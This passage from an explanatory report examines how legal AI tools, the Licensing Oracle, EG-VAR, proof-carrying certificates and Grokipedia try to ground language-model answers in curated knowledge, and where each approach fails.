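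Both figures could be right. Magesh and colleagues made their questions difficult on purpose, and they do not claim to have measured how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, which hard questions can test. Thomson Reuters has not published its questions or grades, so outsiders cannot check the 90%. Even if that figure is right, one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is far from "nearly zero".

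In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis promoted the finding that its tool gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Soon after the test, it released a new version of the tool and restated its claim more carefully, saying "our promise is not perfection" and promising only that the linked citations are free of hallucination.

### Tests and a court case since then

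The products have changed a great deal since 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study tested versions that now look old. The study did not cover Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released that August.

The largest later comparison is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, from October 2025. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, gave 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers working without AI. Accuracy counted for half the score, and the rest depended partly on whether sources supported the answer. All four AI products beat the lawyers. The AI products finished within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). *AI Tools Surpass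 Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that they did worse on questions that involved several jurisdictions or specific citations.

ChatGPT's score suggests that a specialist product no longer guarantees a large advantage. But the test gives no hallucination rate comparable to the 17% to 33% in the Stanford study, and it did not cover the market leaders. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. No independent test of the current Westlaw and Lexis products seems to have appeared in 2026.

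A court decision shows that a newer product can still fail. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined two briefs by Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky. The judges became suspicious because the first brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The briefs cited real authorities, but three of the quotations did not exist. One brief also claimed that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it.

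Howe admitted that a member of his staff had used CoCounsel to draft the briefs and that he had not properly checked the result. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It cited the Stanford study as a warning that tools from trusted legal companies also make mistakes.

This case shows why misgrounded answers are dangerous, although it cannot show how often CoCounsel invents quotations. Anyone who searches for an invented case will fail to find it, but Howe's citations led to real cases, so only a person who read them would have noticed the problem.

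### Giving the store a veto

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) proposes a stricter design than plain retrieval. The Licensing Oracle is a program that releases an answer only if a knowledge graph contains every claim in the answer.

Their main graph describes American rivers in 118,047 triples. One triple, for example, gives the length of the Colorado River as 2,334,000 metres. Most of the data comes from DBpedia, a public database extracted from Wikipedia. Seven rules in SHACL, a standard language for checking such graphs, require, for example, that a river's length be positive and that its source be higher than its mouth.

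With G for the graph and R for the set of rules, the oracle works as follows:

Release the answer if every claim c in it is in G and breaks no rule in R. Otherwise, output "I don't know".

Suppose a user asks how long the Colorado River is:

1. Software retrieves the part of the graph about the river and gives it to the model.
2. The model writes, "The Colorado River is 2,334 kilometres long."
3. Another program turns this sentence into the triple (Colorado River, length, 2,334,000 metres).
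4. The oracle finds the triple in the graph. The length is positive, so the oracle releases the answer.

If the model had written 3,000 kilometres, the oracle would have found no matching triple, and the user would have seen "I don't know". A single unsupported claim blocks the whole answer, even if the claim is true. If the model had given the correct length and added, also correctly, that the river flows through the Grand Canyon, but the graph had no triple for the second claim, the user would not have seen the length.

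A claim that is not in the graph fails before the oracle applies any SHACL rule. The rules can therefore stop only claims that the graph already contains, such as a negative length that someone entered by mistake.

### What "zero false answers" means

Ackermann and Emanuilov report that the oracle gave no false answers. They measured this only on questions that the graph cannot answer:

false-answer rate = wrong answers to these questions ÷ number of these questions

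A rate of zero follows almost directly from the design, because the oracle blocks any claim that is missing from the graph. The rate also depends on step 3, and the evaluation assumed that the software extracts claims perfectly. In practice, the software could misread a false sentence and produce a triple that happens to be in the graph.

The oracle answered 89.1% of the questions correctly. Plain retrieval scored 89.5%, a difference Ackermann and Emanuilov do not consider meaningful. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model they used for plain retrieval, scored 50.1% without documents, so retrieval accounts for nearly all the additional correct answers. The veto matters for the remaining tenth or so of the questions. The plain system could not abstain and got them wrong, while the oracle apparently declined to answer.

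That is an improvement for a user who would rather have no answer than a false one. Training alone did not achieve it. When Ackermann and Emanuilov trained a small model, Gemma 3-4B, to admit ignorance, only 56.7% of its refusals were appropriate.

The test was narrow, however. Its questions came from the same river data as the graph, so an answer that repeated an error in the data could be marked correct. A second test used 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another, and the oracle scored 89.0%. Both subjects fit easily into triples. Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each test only once. They also report that the oracle rejected only half of the claims that broke a SHACL rule, although a program that applied the rules consistently should have rejected them all.

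They call the oracle "necessary and sufficient" for subjects with structured knowledge, but their results do not show that it is necessary, and they concede elsewhere that other designs may work. The oracle checks one triple at a time, so it cannot confirm a conclusion that combines several entries. A 2026 system called EG-VAR tries to fill this gap by proving claims from data tables. The oracle also cannot ask a user who mentions the Colorado River whether they mean the one in Texas or the one that runs through the Grand Canyon.

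A veto of this kind could prevent some of the legal errors. Lexis+ AI once presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. A graph with the triple (*Lopez*, overturned, *Arturo D.*) and a suitable rule would catch this error. But lawyers often ask how the law applies to new facts, and a graph has no entry for an argument nobody has made yet.

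### Ontologies in the prompt and after the answer

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. It contains general axioms, for example that a vegetarian pizza has no meat on it, and may also contain particular facts. In a study they describe as preliminary, researchers put axioms from the Pizza Ontology, a well-known practice example, into a model's prompt. This is easy to set up because it needs no extra checking software, but the model can still contradict the axioms, for example by calling a ham pizza vegetarian.

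*Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that checks a model's answer against an ontology. If the two conflict, the system sends the model an explanation of the conflict, and the model tries again. A prototype reportedly improved accuracy in one narrow subject area.

This check is looser than the Licensing Oracle because it rejects only contradictions. It would reject the vegetarian ham pizza, but if the ontology contained no dates, it would allow an invented date for the first margherita, just as TMM-AI's axioms would allow an invented cure rate for metformin. In that case the oracle would block any date, including the correct one.

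In September 2024, Google released DataGemma, a pair of open models that worked with Data Commons, its public store of statistics from official and other sources. One model learned to write a database query beside each figure in its draft, so that software could look up the stored number. The other turned the user's question into queries, and software put the resulting tables into the prompt. Either method can supply a correct number, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

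### Missed passages, misread passages and missing facts

Legal tools display the documents they retrieve, which allowed Magesh and colleagues to work out probable causes for the hallucinations. An answer could have more than one cause:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong place, wrong law or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
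| The model reasoned badly from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Some searches failed because the software matched words and missed the legal issue. A bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was about negligence. In another search, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude" instead of one about the unrelated "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts.

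Westlaw's search often found useful passages, which the model then misread. One decision said the company behind the online game *Second Life* had announced it would recognise players' intellectual property, and Westlaw's answer attributed this position to the court. Several other answers stated the opposite of what a court had decided. The correct text was already in the collection, so a better collection would not have prevented these mistakes, though a more capable model might avoid many of them.

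Missing facts cause a different problem if a system assumes that anything not in its source is false. Database specialists call this the closed-world assumption, and it works only for complete lists. An airline can safely conclude that somebody not on the passenger list has no seat. DBpedia's river data has many gaps, so a system that made the same assumption would deny that some real tributaries exist.

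Retrieval can produce this error even when the collection is complete, because the model receives only a few passages. In *Reid v. Fargo*, the Supreme Court expressly relied on an earlier case about a ship called the *Hesper*, but Westlaw's tool wrongly answered that the decision does not mention that case. The model may not have received the relevant page.

The Licensing Oracle avoids the worst form of the mistake because it outputs "I don't know" instead of "no". But it gives the same reply whether a claim conflicts with the graph or the graph has no information about it, so a user who asks about a tributary cannot tell which has happened.

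People can fill the gaps in a graph by hand, but this is slow and can introduce errors and bias. Ackermann and Emanuilov had a language model infer much of the missing information, mainly alternative river names and some measurements. About 15% of the attributes in their graph came from the model, which makes the check partly circular. If a river is 120 kilometres long and the model guesses 80, the graph records 80 as a fact. The oracle would then release a chatbot's answer of 80 kilometres and block the correct answer of 120. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge the problem and recommend that future tests use only data from authoritative or human-curated sources.

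## EG-VAR: proving claims from data tables

EG-VAR answers questions about data tables, and every answer it marks "Verified" comes with a proof that Lean can check. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes it as a path towards eliminating hallucination in claims about data. Unlike the Licensing Oracle, EG-VAR can combine several entries and calculate with them.

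Ren built the system because language models do not always use what their tools return. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up the populations of Egypt and Yemen in a table that Ren had altered. The lookup returned 12 for Egypt and 25,252,000 for Yemen, but the model answered that Egypt had more people.

### From a table cell to a proof

EG-VAR has four parts:

1. **A tool reads the table.** This is an ordinary program that looks up cells and works out sums, counts, averages and rankings. It attests each result, which means that it records the query, the table and the value. The language model can request an attestation but cannot write one.
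2. **A curator's rules give the values a meaning.** The tool attests only what is in the table, for example that a certain row has the largest number in a column. A rule, which Ren calls a "lift", turns this into a claim about the world. Lean treats lifts as axioms.
3. **The model proposes an answer and a proof.** The proof may use only attested values, lifts and the rules of logic.
4. **Lean's kernel checks the proof.** After a set number of failed attempts, the system abstains.

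Every table needs its own lifts. Ren's table of country populations has 63 lifts, and each can serve many questions. If no lift leads to the kind of claim a question requires, the model cannot prove an answer and the system abstains.

The three lower grades of evidence are "Supported", "Plausible" and "Speculative". A conclusion cannot have a higher grade than its weakest premise, so a guess cannot become "Verified" later in an argument.

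### One question, from start to certificate

Ren works through the question "Which crater has the largest diameter?" using a table of lunar craters. The formal goal requires a name and a number, with Verified evidence that the named crater has the largest diameter and that the number is its size.

1. The model asks the tool for the row with the largest value in the column "diameter (km)", and for the name in that row.
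2. The tool returns "cleopatra" and 78.
3. The system writes two facts into a Lean file: row r has the largest diameter, 78, and the name in row r is "cleopatra".
4. The curator's lift for this table is: if row r has the largest value v in a column, and the name in row r is n, then n has the largest value, v. With the two facts, it gives "Cleopatra has the largest diameter, 78 km".
5. The model submits "cleopatra" with a short proof that applies the lift. The kernel accepts it, and the system publishes the answer.

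The Lean file is the certificate. Anyone who has it, along with the lifts and EG-VAR's library, can recheck the proof without running a language model.

The tool compared the diameters, and Lean then checked only that the published answer follows from the tool's result and the lift.

The answer is also wrong about the Moon, which has much larger craters, such as Clavius, which is more than 200 kilometres wide. The lift from "largest in this table" to "largest" is correct only if the table lists every crater, so this axiom also relies on the closed-world assumption.

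Other proofs combine several results. One question asks how many more people the Spanish Inquisition executed in Córdoba than in Valencia, counting executions in effigy. The tool attests four numbers, and Lean checks the final calculation:

(17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34

### What the two theorems guarantee

Ren's first theorem covers answers that the system marks Verified and whose proofs use only permitted axioms. In these proofs, every table value comes from a successful tool call in the system's log, and every other axiom comes from Lean, EG-VAR's library or the curator's lifts. The second theorem is that each accepted step follows from these axioms by Lean's rules, which a working kernel already ensures.

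The first theorem offers more than TMM-AI's because it ties a certificate to a record of what a program read, and outsiders can inspect that record.

Both theorems assume that the kernel, EG-VAR's library of about 1,000 lines, and the Python program that runs the tools all work correctly. Ren proves the first theorem by going through the Python code and listing every place where it writes an axiom into the Lean file. If a tool skipped a row when adding up a column, the total would be wrong even though the proof could still be valid.

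The theorems do not cover three other possible errors:

- The formal goal may not mean what the user asked.
- A lift may misinterpret the table.
- The table itself may be wrong.

The printed proof about Córdoba relies on compiled code, as Harmonic's Olympiad proofs did. This adds an axiom that is not on Ren's list of permitted axioms, so the audit should reject the proof. However, Ren reports that every proof in the main test passed.

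### The test with the formal goals supplied

Ren tested the system on 120 questions, each about a different table, from the table question-answering collection TableBench. Language models did most of the curator's work. Claude Sonnet wrote the formal goals and lifts, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Only questions judged unambiguous in this process were selected. Ren looked for systematic faults but did not correct individual entries.

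In the main test, EG-VAR received the finished formal goal for each question. Sonnet 4.6 was the model in every row:

| Method | Right answers (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Sonnet with the table only | 107 (89.2%) |
| Sonnet with all the tools | 113 (94.2%) |
| Sonnet with the same tools as EG-VAR | 114 (95.0%) |
| EG-VAR | 120 (100%) |

The last two rows differ in more than proof checking. The formal goal in EG-VAR already specified which column, rows and calculation the question required, whereas Sonnet had to work these out when it answered without EG-VAR. EG-VAR's score therefore mostly measures how often the model found a proof.

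The six questions on which the two methods differed show how much the results depended on the goals. One asked which "time" had the lowest local magnitude, a measure of an earthquake's size. Sonnet gave a time of day, 08:36, but the reference answer was a date, 27 November 1954. Another asked for the total population of regions with more than a certain percentage of Manchus, an ethnic group in China. EG-VAR proved the reference answer, 3,123,625,869, which is more than twice the population of China, probably because the sum counts some areas more than once. Sonnet answered 153,259,452, which counted as wrong.

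On the other four questions, Sonnet seems to have made real mistakes, such as averaging the wrong rows in a table of television audiences. Ren acknowledges that the difference comes partly from the curator's choice of reading, not just from proof checking.

The evaluation does not include a simpler program that receives the same formal goal and copies the tool's result into the answer without using Lean. About 88% of the questions needed only one result from the tool, and on these such a program might also have scored close to 100%. The perfect score is slightly uncertain, because an appendix describes a question from this test on which EG-VAR abstained.

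### When a model writes the goal

In practice, nobody supplies a formal goal with each question, so Ren reran the 120 questions with a language model translating them into formal goals. The lifts still came from the earlier process.

| Outcome | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Different answer under another defensible reading | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Error in the benchmark | 1.7% | 1.7% |
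| Wrong formalization | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Abstained after the kernel rejected the proof | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Gave up | 4.2% | 0.0% |

According to the appendix, Opus, the stronger model, attempted only the nine questions that Sonnet had formalized wrongly or given up on, and got four right. The 87.5% in the Opus column seems to come from adding these four to Sonnet's 101 correct answers, for 105 of 120. This is Opus's accuracy only if it would also have answered those 101 questions correctly.

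Sonnet's 3.3% is four questions, and the kernel accepted a proof for each:

- Asked how many hurricanes occurred in September, the model looked for cells containing exactly "September", although the column had entries such as "September 1979". It answered 9 instead of 19.
- Asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies, it averaged all the oil and gas companies in the table.
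- Asked about total goals, it used the column for league goals.
- Asked about mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it left out the country.

Sonnet abstained or gave up on 8 questions and answered the other 112. Four of those answers, or one in 28, were certified but answered the wrong question. A user would have seen the same "Verified" label on them as on the correct ones. *EG-VAR*, a companion paper, calls such cases "formalizer mistakes" and separates them from gaps in the evidence or the deduction.

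In the Congo case, the model had recorded that it was filtering by country, but the goal it wrote contained no such filter. Ren points out that a simple program could compare the two and catch this kind of mistake. The other mistakes are harder to catch automatically, because each formal goal was a sensible question on its own.

### Italy's $50 economy

Ren also tested whether the system follows a table that conflicts with what the model learned in training. One set of tables contained absurd changes, such as a GDP of $50 for Italy. The other contained plausible ones, such as a height of 4,500 metres for Mont Blanc, which made it lower than Monte Rosa at 4,634. Each set had 20 questions comparing two things, and an answer counted as right if it agreed with the altered table.

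| Method | Sonnet, absurd changes | Sonnet, plausible changes | Haiku, absurd changes | Haiku, plausible changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Same tools as EG-VAR | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

EG-VAR followed the table every time. It also did so on the absurd tables when Sonnet wrote the formal goals. Without EG-VAR, Sonnet did better on some questions when told to answer "according to the table", but it still chose Egypt over Yemen in all three attempts.

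Haiku, a smaller model, followed the tables just as reliably with tools and no proof. Sonnet's failures with tools were also concentrated in two subjects, country populations and the economies of European cities. Ren had predicted that absurd changes would mislead Sonnet in at least three of five subjects, but the paper reports that they did so in only one.

Users often need a model to follow the table. An accountant checking a company's report wants the figures in that report, and a new census may contradict the figures a model learned. Sonnet's tendency to rely on its memory would be harmful in both cases.

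But Italy's GDP is more than two trillion dollars. If a user asks whether Italy or another country in the altered table has the larger economy, EG-VAR names the other country and marks the answer Verified. A careful human reader would suspect a typing error. EG-VAR does not compare the figure with other sources, although Ren plans to add a step that would lower a claim's grade when sources disagree. The test counted Sonnet's answer of "Egypt" as a failure, even though Egypt does have more people than Yemen. A certificate from EG-VAR therefore shows only that an answer agrees with a source, which may be mistaken or invented.

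The evidence for EG-VAR comes from one author, Ren, who has published the code. No independent replication seems to have appeared. Each question used a single table, most results come from one run, and the samples of 20 are small. A system that departed from the table on one question in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time.

### Certificates for parts of an answer

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, also uses Lean but does not try to prove that an answer is true. It attaches certificates to the calculations around a language model. One certificate, for example, concerns how much of an answer the retrieved documents support:

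1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each with a weight for its importance.
2. Another model scores how strongly the documents support and contradict each claim.
3. A program classes each claim as supported, contradicted, contested (both) or unknown (neither).
4. The system releases the answer if the supported claims have enough of the total weight and the contradicted and contested claims have little enough.

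Lean can check the last two steps. The first two depend on language models, and Koomullil lists the accuracy of both models among five assumptions that no proof can establish. Koomullil recommends testing the second model every month on expert-labelled examples, and also concedes that retrieval from propaganda "still produces well-grounded propaganda". This is the same as the Italian problem, but with documents instead of a table.

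Koomullil tested this certificate on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. It caught all 264 answers that contained an inserted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. A language model that simply looked for contradictions caught 97.7% and wrongly blocked 4.4%. The certificate caught about six more contradictory answers than the language model did, but it also blocked about four more good ones.

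Even this comparison somewhat overstates how well the certificate works. The certificate wrongly blocked 22.7% of good answers at the threshold Koomullil had registered in advance. Koomullil also reworded three of the six hypotheses between runs, after the data showed that the original versions could not succeed, and explained each change.

When an answer fails the check, the system can still release part of it, choosing the claims with the highest total weight that together satisfy all its rules. In Koomullil's invented medical example, the documents contradict a claim that the patient has no relevant allergy. The system withholds that claim, an unsupported follow-up schedule and the recommended drug, whose safety depends on the allergy check. It releases the diagnosis and the dose frequency. The released answer satisfies every rule but gives the patient a dose frequency without naming the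 drug.

Certificates from successive stages can also combine. Each stage has a margin m, the largest change in its input that leaves its decision the same, and a gain g, the most by which it can enlarge a change. For two stages, the whole system tolerates a change of

min(m₁, m₂ ÷ g₁)

Suppose the first stage tolerates a change of 0.10 but can double any change it passes on, and the second stage tolerates 0.12. The whole system then tolerates only 0.06, because the first stage could double a larger change to more than 0.12. Lean has checked the two-stage rule, but none of the pilots tested it on a working system.

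A second pilot gave mostly negative results. Koomullil tested whether changing a question's meaning shifted its numerical representation in search software more than rewording it did. For 209 short questions, every change of meaning caused a larger shift than every rewording in only 30% of cases with one program and 20% with another. The targets were 80% and 60%. For 64 long paragraphs, the figures were 98% to 100%. A certificate can give the correct size of a shift, but for short questions that size does not reliably indicate whether the meaning changed.

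The third pilot checked an AI agent's file operations against formal rules. The certificates blocked 12 of 18 unsafe actions, while a simple list of forbidden commands blocked 5. The certificates fell well short of the 95% target because the rules did not forbid the other six actions.

### Which scientific claims could take this form

EG-VAR can prove claims about the totals, counts, averages and rankings of values in a table, and about comparisons between them. Many scientific results begin as claims of this type. Suppose a trial gives metformin to 100 people and a placebo to another 100, and a table records how much each person's blood sugar changed. EG-VAR could prove that average blood sugar fell further in the metformin group. It could also prove claims about the number of species in a survey or the brightest star in a catalogue, as long as they cover only what the survey or catalogue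 records. A fabricated average would have no proof unless someone had fabricated the table too.

"Metformin lowers blood sugar" is a causal claim, so calculating sums or averages from the table is not enough to prove it. A curator could write a lift such as "if people who take a drug have lower blood sugar than people who do not, the drug lowers blood sugar". In a well-run randomised trial, that conclusion would be reasonable, though the difference could still be due to chance. But in a survey of the general population, people who take metformin probably have higher blood sugar than average, because doctors prescribe it for diabetes. If someone applied the matching lift for higher blood sugar to that survey, EG-VAR could certify that metformin raises blood sugar. The table and the proof would both be correct, but the lift would be wrong.

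Whether such a lift is justified depends on how researchers chose the groups, who dropped out and what else differed between them. Curators could add conditions covering these factors, but someone would have to judge whether a particular study met them. Most of the scientific argument would then be in an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

General claims have a similar problem, which the Vienna Circle faced with the law that all copper conducts electricity. A lift from "every sample in the table" to "all copper" would assume what the scientist wants to establish.

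Statistics can support a narrower step, from a sample to the population it came from. For quantities between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of n independent random observations is wrong by t or more:

probability ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 1,000 observations and an error of 0.05, the limit is about 1.3%. Lean can check this calculation, but not whether the observations were independent and random. Koomullil applies such bounds to repeated outputs of a language model, and lists the outputs' independence among the five assumptions that no proof can establish. If the certificate names this assumption, readers can at least challenge it.

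Ren hopes that publishers will eventually supply formal rules with their data, so that curators do not have to write lifts for every table. A homeopathic journal could publish an accurate table in which most patients improved, along with a rule that a remedy works if most people who take it get better. Lean would then accept a valid proof that the remedy works, even though many of those patients would have recovered without treatment.

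## Grokipedia: who decides what the layer contains

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Grok, the company's language model, writes the articles and accepts or rejects proposed corrections. xAI controls claims about almost every subject, whereas a curator for EG-VAR writes rules for one table at a time. Other companies' chatbots already cite Grokipedia.

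### The plan to rewrite human knowledge

In June 2025 Musk announced that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data learn too much garbage.

Musk's other reason for creating Grokipedia was his objection to Wikipedia. Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025) quotes the investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, calling Wikipedia "hopelessly biased". Sacks complained that left-wing activists guard its biographies against reasonable corrections, and that AI developers trust it as training data. Musk, who had already accused Wikipedia of spreading propaganda, first announced Grokipedia in reply to Sacks. Castanet's *Elon Musk launches Grokipedia to compete with online encyclopedia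 Wikipedia* gives his goal for the new site as "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth".

Sacks was right that Wikipedia matters for training. It made up 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025). It is harder to tell whether Wikipedia is biased, because most studies of Grokipedia measure only how the two encyclopedias differ. Some complaints about Wikipedia hold up in individual cases. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him, but the article dwelt on trivial events and contained no criticism of his work. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), he says he thinks AI could help Wikipedia's editors add context and balance.

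### How Grok writes and corrects articles

According to Musk, programmers told Grok to "cycle through the million most popular articles in Wikipedia and add, modify, and delete". Grok also added material from elsewhere on the internet. Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026. *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA* (Espinosa Wang, 2026) reports that xAI has published neither an account of how the platform works nor its guidelines for reviewing corrections.

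Readers cannot edit an article, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. Each article has a public log of these decisions. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. Grok's own programs submitted 57.8% of them, so the same model often proposed a change and then judged it.

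In the early months, suggestions typically received a decision in about three minutes. Some people preferred this to arguing with Wikipedia's volunteers. IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?* describes Nuseir Yassin, a video maker who estimated that his 10,000-word entry was 95% accurate, though it reported a divorce and he had never married. He was impressed that he could seek a correction without "begging an anonymous editor".

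Decisions on suggested edits stopped around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson suggested adding the undisputed fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and received no decision. 13,002 suggestions were waiting by August, and the researchers found no article that had changed since April. The log had also become unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, the software could no longer find the passages that readers had highlighted, so it relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, even where the article still contained the change.

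Updates resumed in late September. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reports that xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, released version 0.3 on 30 September with a new list of the latest edits on the homepage. In November, Adair still found that articles were often out of date.

### What Grok copied and what it rewrote

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site, in the days after the launch. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of Wikipedia's parent organisation, but did this study independently. The researchers cut each article into short passages and compared them by meaning with passages from the Wikipedia article of the same title, using the same kind of numerical representation as legal search tools.

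About 56% of the articles carried a notice that they adapted Wikipedia's text. Their similarity to Wikipedia averaged 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The others averaged 0.77, but some of these also copied Wikipedia word for word. An article on an Indian power station reproduced the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". The scores compare meaning, so 0.77 does not mean that Grok copied 77% of the words. A single altered word could also change an article's slant without affecting its score much.

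Grok was more likely to rewrite articles that Wikipedia's editors had worked on most. Among articles on controversial topics, 93.1% lacked the notice. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of references was the strongest predictor of a rewrite. Grok was also more likely to rewrite pages where editors had recently undone each other's changes.

Hadad and colleagues then mapped who does what to whom in articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The maps were largely the same in both encyclopedias and differed mainly in praise, blame and the language of conflict. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (2026) compared six disputed topics, including abortion, gun control and climate change, and found that Grokipedia was modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. The comparison cannot show which is closer to neutral.

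### Which sources Grokipedia cites

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed. Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to rate the citations in both encyclopedias:

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
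| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The last row partly reflects length, since a longer article has more chances to cite a bad source. The comparison's bigger weakness is that Wikipedia's own editors wrote the list, and Musk rejects their judgement. So Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with scores that combine outside ratings of news sites. Wikipedia did better again, with 27.4% of its citations going to sites in the upper part of the scale, against 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither set of ratings covers more than half of the citations.

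Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These were a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations, but its article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths among the Clintons' associates, used InfoWars reports without warning readers about the source. An encyclopedia may have good reason to cite InfoWars in other cases, such as an article about the site itself.

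*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's were longer and had fewer references per word. Where paired articles differed sharply, Grokipedia's cited news outlets further to the right than Wikipedia's, mainly on history, religion, literature and art. The sample came from Wikipedia's most-edited pages, which are probably weighted towards contentious subjects, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*.

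Studies disagree about whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 19 of the 100 websites Grokipedia cited most at launch were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. But Mehdizadeh and colleagues, using 1,000 article pairs from September 2026, found that academic work made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia may have changed between the studies, but their methods also differ. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as Google Books. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the book itself, which is a better way to find out what kind of work supports a claim.

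### Medicine and pseudoscience

No study seems to have measured how accurate Grokipedia's medical articles are, so the evidence consists of individual cases. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* found that Grokipedia's treatment of vaccines and autism gave prominent space to discredited authors with retracted papers and left readers unsure that vaccines do not cause autism. Espinosa Wang cites a Wired report that one entry blamed pornography for helping AIDS to spread. Grokipedia cited Ancient Origins, a website that critics accuse of promoting pseudoscience, 7,665 times.

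The retracted papers in the autism example exist, so a checker that only confirmed that each citation leads to a real document would pass the article. The article would still mislead readers about the evidence.

*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* compared Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks in 2014. The information was 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete. Researchers could test Grokipedia the same way, which would be more informative than collecting its worst articles.

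### When the layer feeds on its own output

Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations in Grokipedia to conversations with Grok. In one conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok described the material it provided as partly solid and partly speculative. A claim from its answer later appeared near the start of Verhofstadt's entry, with the conversation cited as the source.

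Other models also cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson report that a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a marketing software company, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 70 times as many.

An error can then acquire sources it doesn't deserve. Yassin's imaginary divorce could have spread like this:

1. Grokipedia reports the divorce.
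2. A chatbot repeats it and cites Grokipedia.
3. A website copies the chatbot's answer.
4. Grok finds the website and adds it to the entry as another source.

Each step is faithful to the one before, as EG-VAR was to a false figure for Italy's GDP, but nobody has checked whether Yassin ever married. Two sources count as separate evidence only if neither got the claim from the other.

Retraining Grok on its own rewrite could add to the problem. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and a rewrite makes 1% of the 9,800 true claims false. That adds 98 errors, so the model must correct 98 of the original 200, or 49%, to break even. If the original had fewer false claims, the model would have to correct a larger share of them. In the next round, the same model has to find its own mistakes, some of which it may have made because its training data contained the same falsehoods.

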